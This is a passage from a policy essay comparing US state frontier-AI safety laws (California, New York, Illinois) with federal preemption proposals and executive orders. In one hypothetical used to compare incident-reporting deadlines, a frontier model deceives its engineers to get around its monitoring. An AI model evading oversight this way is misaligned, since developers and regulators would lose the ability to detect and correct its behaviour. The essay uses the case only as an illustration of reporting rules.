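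This is the kind of harm that Aidan Chau, the founder of Maple, feared from a New York bill. It is hard to say how often it would have happened. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* argues that training budgets were growing so fast that the bill would soon have covered harmless models, and that developers could not have released them openly. The state agency could have raised the computing threshold in response, but it could have raised the $100 million threshold only to match inflation. *SB 1047*, an analysis in the Accountable AI newsletter, argues that the worry about startups and open models is unconvincing. The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably get elsewhere, which would have made many releases easier to defend. Still, the concern about open models is the strongest part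 of the case that SB 1047 would have hurt startups.

### California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to study frontier models. Its leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had called SB 1047 "troubling". Senator Scott Wiener then wrote a second bill, SB 53, which his office described as turning AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. McKay writes in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against this bill too. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

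The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to the large ones. SB 53 doesn't require audits or a shutdown mechanism, and it doesn't forbid releasing a risky model. It bars California's cities and counties from passing new rules on the same subject, which prevents a patchwork inside the state.

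Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York soon followed SB 53 closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

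The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Rinehart had complained that the bill added record-keeping rules on top of independent audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act does not require audits. The act also does not ban the release of risky models, so if this was the bill that worried Chau, the final version is much less of a threat to Maple.

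Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. The Abundance Institute will probably dislike the requirement, since CalMatters' *Abundance Institute*, a page on its recorded positions, lists the group as opposed to SB 813, a California bill on independent verification organizations.

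| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
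| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; some duties in 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. This is close to the opposite of a patchwork, and roughly the spillover Chilson and Rinehart predicted.

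### One incident in two states

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue uses an unreleased frontier model in its San Francisco and New York offices. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers find signs in the logs that the model deceived them to get around its monitoring. The apparent deception wasn't part of a test and points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but nobody is hurt. California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words, and this would qualify in both states.

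Under the final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours to report an incident start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the logs are enough to support that belief, the New York report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its deadline is March 16 at the earliest.

The company can write one report and send it to both states on Wednesday. Both states require the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Both also allow the company to file an amended report later. Meeting New York's deadline also meets California's, but the company must file in both states because neither accepts a report to the other as a substitute. California's report goes to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's goes to a new office in its Department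 of Financial Services. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws would have required the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

If the engineers discover on March 10 that a logging error had made normal behavior look like deception, the company still had to report to New York, because at the time it had a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. California's rule didn't require a report, because there was no actual incident and the company could have waited to finish its investigation.

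Pozza and colleagues call parts of the RAISE Act a "marked departure" from California's law. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement about its ownership and pay a share of the new office's costs. California requires neither. California also lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule for its summaries of internal risks, while New York's office must approve any alternative. If the company used the model only in San Francisco, New York's law probably wouldn't apply, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

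For a company with $2 billion in revenue, most of this is a small additional expense. Illinois's audits will probably cost more, but that expense comes from one strict rule, not from conflicting rules. Skadden suggests that developers consider how to combine their Illinois compliance programs with those for the other two states. Companies with less revenue are exempt from most of these duties, and companies that don't train frontier models from all of them.

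The laws may not stay this similar. New York's new office can write its own rules, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that the two states now share.

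## The federal rules proposed in place of state laws

Koopman and his colleagues would rather have one set of federal rules than trust the states to keep their laws similar. Koopman offers the 1990s internet as a model in his December 2025 op-ed, but the detailed proposals come from his colleagues. Most are in the document that Chilson and Smith sent the Trump administration on March 14, 2025, when it was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. The document carries the Institute's name, with a note that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the Institute's.

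### The March 2025 requests

Chilson and Smith wanted the president to start with an executive order. Under the order, six federal departments would publish guidance on which state AI rules could cost a state federal money. That money would include subsidies for chip factories and grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for high-speed internet in places that lack it. A state could still pass an AI law, but its legislators would have to decide whether the law was worth the lost funds. The order would also speed up federal permits in AI-friendly states, exempt federal contractors from state AI rules that hindered their work, and have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comment on how state bills would affect competition.

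They also asked for legislation. A preemption statute would override restrictive state rules or prohibit certain kinds of state AI law altogether. They suggested three more specific laws as well:

- A liability law would limit how far developers of general-purpose models have to pay for damage that other people cause with them.
- A safe harbor would list some light-touch practices. A developer of general-purpose models that followed them would be exempt from other state and federal requirements.
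- A right to compute would stop governments from restricting the lawful use of computing power unless the restriction was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state that wanted to cap the size of training runs, for example, would have to meet that test.

The safe harbor comes closest to solving the problem Koopman describes, because one list would replace many. But Chilson and Smith didn't write the list, and the safe harbor would protect only developers of general-purpose models, so Fernhill, the invented startup whose software ranks job applicants, probably wouldn't qualify.

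Their proposed regulatory sandbox would serve a similar purpose to Utah's AI Learning Laboratory. A startup making diagnostic software, for instance, would apply to join and sign a temporary agreement with the relevant federal agency. The agency would relax some of its rules while officials monitored the product, and the results could lead to permanent changes. This could help the startup a good deal with federal rules, but its duties under state law would stay the same.

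The last tool was litigation. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress hasn't acted. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. As Thierer summarizes one test, a state law may be unconstitutional if its costs to interstate commerce substantially outweigh its benefits inside the state. Chilson and Smith asked the attorney general to prepare a brief and a strategy to support a private lawsuit on these grounds. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that proposals in California and New York risk failing the test.

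Such suits are hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A company challenging an AI law would also need to show what the law costs, and hardly anyone has measured that.

### Who would be liable for a deepfake

Chilson and Smith believe the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models, which they describe as general-purpose software that poses no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies it. Suppose a man uses an image app to make a sexual picture of a coworker and posts it online. A small company built the app on a much larger company's general-purpose model.

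Under their approach, the man would be liable. They cite New York's deepfake law as a good example because it targets people who create and distribute harmful content. The app company might also be liable, since they want the law to focus on deployers and whoever most directly caused the harm. The model's developer would not be liable. If the app company were a startup, this rule would protect its supplier but could leave the startup liable.

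They argue that developers need protection because nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model, and because the threat of lawsuits would lead developers to restrict useful features. They also expect litigation to hurt small and open-source developers most. These concerns are reasonable, especially for open models, because users can download an open model and remove its safeguards. But the coworker may never find out who made the picture, or the man may have no money. The developer of a closed model may be able to block such pictures for every user.

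Congress has leaned toward holding users liable. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue individuals who knowingly make or distribute these images, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). A state could also impose design duties, such as requiring filters, without holding the developer liable for what a user did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* draws this distinction and gives California's chatbot law, which requires protocols for users in crisis, as an example of a design duty.

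### The moratorium

Two months after the submission, House Republicans took the much blunter approach of including a ten-year moratorium in their budget bill. During that time, no state or city could enforce a law specifically targeting AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classifies this as express preemption, meaning that Congress states in the law itself which state rules it overrides.

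Supporters in the Senate cut the period to five years, added exceptions and applied it only to states that accepted new BEAD money, according to LawAI, a research group that studies AI law. The Senate still voted 99–1 to remove the provision on July 1, 2025.

LawAI mainly objects that the moratorium would have nearly eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". The Carnegie Endowment points out that earlier preemption laws usually came with a federal rule. The Supreme Court has also limited Congress's power to bar state laws without one. Tech Policy Press' *A New Section 230* compares preemption to the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Koopman admires the internet policy of that decade, while these critics blame it for toxic content and a lack of accountability.

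One reply is that general laws against fraud, negligence and dangerous products would still apply to AI. But Just Security notes that chatbot developers facing lawsuits over suicides and violence deny liability under those laws. They argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. The courts may reject both arguments, but if they accept them, a family in a state without a chatbot law could be left with no claim.

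Barkley accepts that preemption might be imperfect but thinks it would still be far better than fragmented rules. Chilson has supported a time limit on preemption. In January 2026 he signed a coalition letter, posted by Independent Women (2026), arguing that temporary preemption would avoid "locking in a permanent regulatory outcome" before people fully understood the technology. A time limit would shorten any gap in protection, but it wouldn't help people harmed in the meantime.

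### The December 2025 order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank whose report opposed the idea. That attempt failed too. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Like Koopman, he complained that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The table compares the order with what Chilson and Smith requested nine months earlier.

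| Request in March 2025 | In the December 2025 order? |
|---|---|
| Declare support for a single, light-touch national regime | Yes, a "minimally burdensome" one |
| Regulate uses of AI, not models | No |
| Withhold federal funds from states with certain AI laws | Yes, for part of the BEAD money; agencies must consider similar conditions on other grants |
| Speed up permits in AI-friendly states | No |
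| Exempt federal contractors from some state AI rules | No |
| Have the FTC comment on state bills | No; the FTC must explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that alter truthful AI outputs |
| Propose a preemption statute | Yes, but not for child safety, most data center rules or states' own use of AI |
| Liability limit, safe harbor and right to compute | No |
| Support private Commerce Clause suits | Partly; a Justice Department task force must challenge state laws itself |
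| Create a federal sandbox | No |

The two documents agree on the broad strategy and on using federal money as leverage, but the order left out most of the Institute's specific proposals and added others, such as a possible federal disclosure standard for AI models. The overlap isn't evidence that the Institute influenced the order. The Senate's version of the moratorium, for example, had already tied BEAD money to state AI laws.

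An executive order can't displace state law by itself. It can direct federal agencies, but they have only the powers Congress has given them, and this order limits its funding conditions to what federal law allows. Its effects so far have been modest. When Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed them in June 2026 for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by creating the task force in January. The Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of onerous state laws, so the funding condition had nothing to apply to and work on a disclosure standard couldn't begin.

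The task force's one success was in Colorado, where it joined xAI's lawsuit. Chilson and Smith had requested similar help for private plaintiffs, although the Justice Department argued equal protection rather than interstate commerce. Jung points out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and that the government would have a harder job if a company like xAI didn't sue first. In his view, only Congress can preempt state laws broadly.

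### Proposals in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that the framework gave no details on how to turn its proposals into legislation.

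This framework is closer to Chilson and Smith's ideas than the December order was. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states could still enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection, but they could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon". They also could not hold developers liable for unlawful acts that third parties commit with their systems. In the deepfake example, the coworker could sue the man but could not use state law to hold the model's developer responsible for what he did.

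Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June called the Great American AI Act. Its preemption of state laws would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Jung explains that the preemption would cover state laws specifically about developing models, but not those about deploying, offering or using AI. LawAI thinks Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Anthropic also wanted courts to interpret any preemption narrowly.

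Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require the largest developers to manage risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents, and would set a single national standard for these duties (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees that day.

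Neither proposal would do much for the startups in Koopman's argument, because most of the state laws that small companies deal with concern the use of AI, and these bills would leave those laws in place. Fernhill's customers would still have to follow Colorado's rules on hiring software, and companies that run chatbots would still face different requirements in different states. The direct savings would go mostly to the few developers covered by the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Startups might benefit indirectly, since no state could pass a stricter law that kept new models off the market.

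The FRONTIER Act also supports the argument that states are useful test beds, because several of its requirements resemble those states had already adopted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills through June 2026 and finds that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. CSIS suggests that Congress could use the enacted laws as a blueprint. Chilson objects that the effects of state experiments cross state lines. That objection is serious for a law like SB 1047 but weaker against SB 53's reporting rules, which Congress can copy or discard after seeing how they work.

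### Federal control over model releases

A single federal regime might still be strict. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone until July 1. Startups that relied on Fable 5 lost access with almost no warning. Maple's founder had worried about losing access to models because of a state law, but this loss resulted from a federal order.

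That same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

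Chilson, the Institute's head of AI policy, and Thierer (2026) called the shutdown "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* and warned that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models. They had already opposed a suggestion by the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett that the government approve advanced models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Chilson's newsletter, uses the history of beta blockers to argue against such licensing. The agency approved the first of these heart drugs three years after it was available in Europe, then took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. Chilson cited the June article again on June 30, in testimony for a House hearing on competitiveness and supply chains.

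Chilson and Thierer want Congress to pass "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and civilians in charge. This goes further than the March 2025 submission, which proposed a safe harbor for model developers but no safety law for frontier models. It still fits Chilson's dislike of official discretion, since a company could learn in advance from a published standard what could get its model blocked.

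Congress may write a stricter law than Koopman would like. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three state frontier laws lets a state block unsafe models. The draft is closer to SB 1047, which Chilson and Barkley campaigned against.

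In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, proposed requiring independent evaluations of leading AI companies and making developers legally liable for the risks they create (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). His liability proposal is nearly the opposite of the liability limit that Chilson and Smith requested. Any preemption bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress takes office in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
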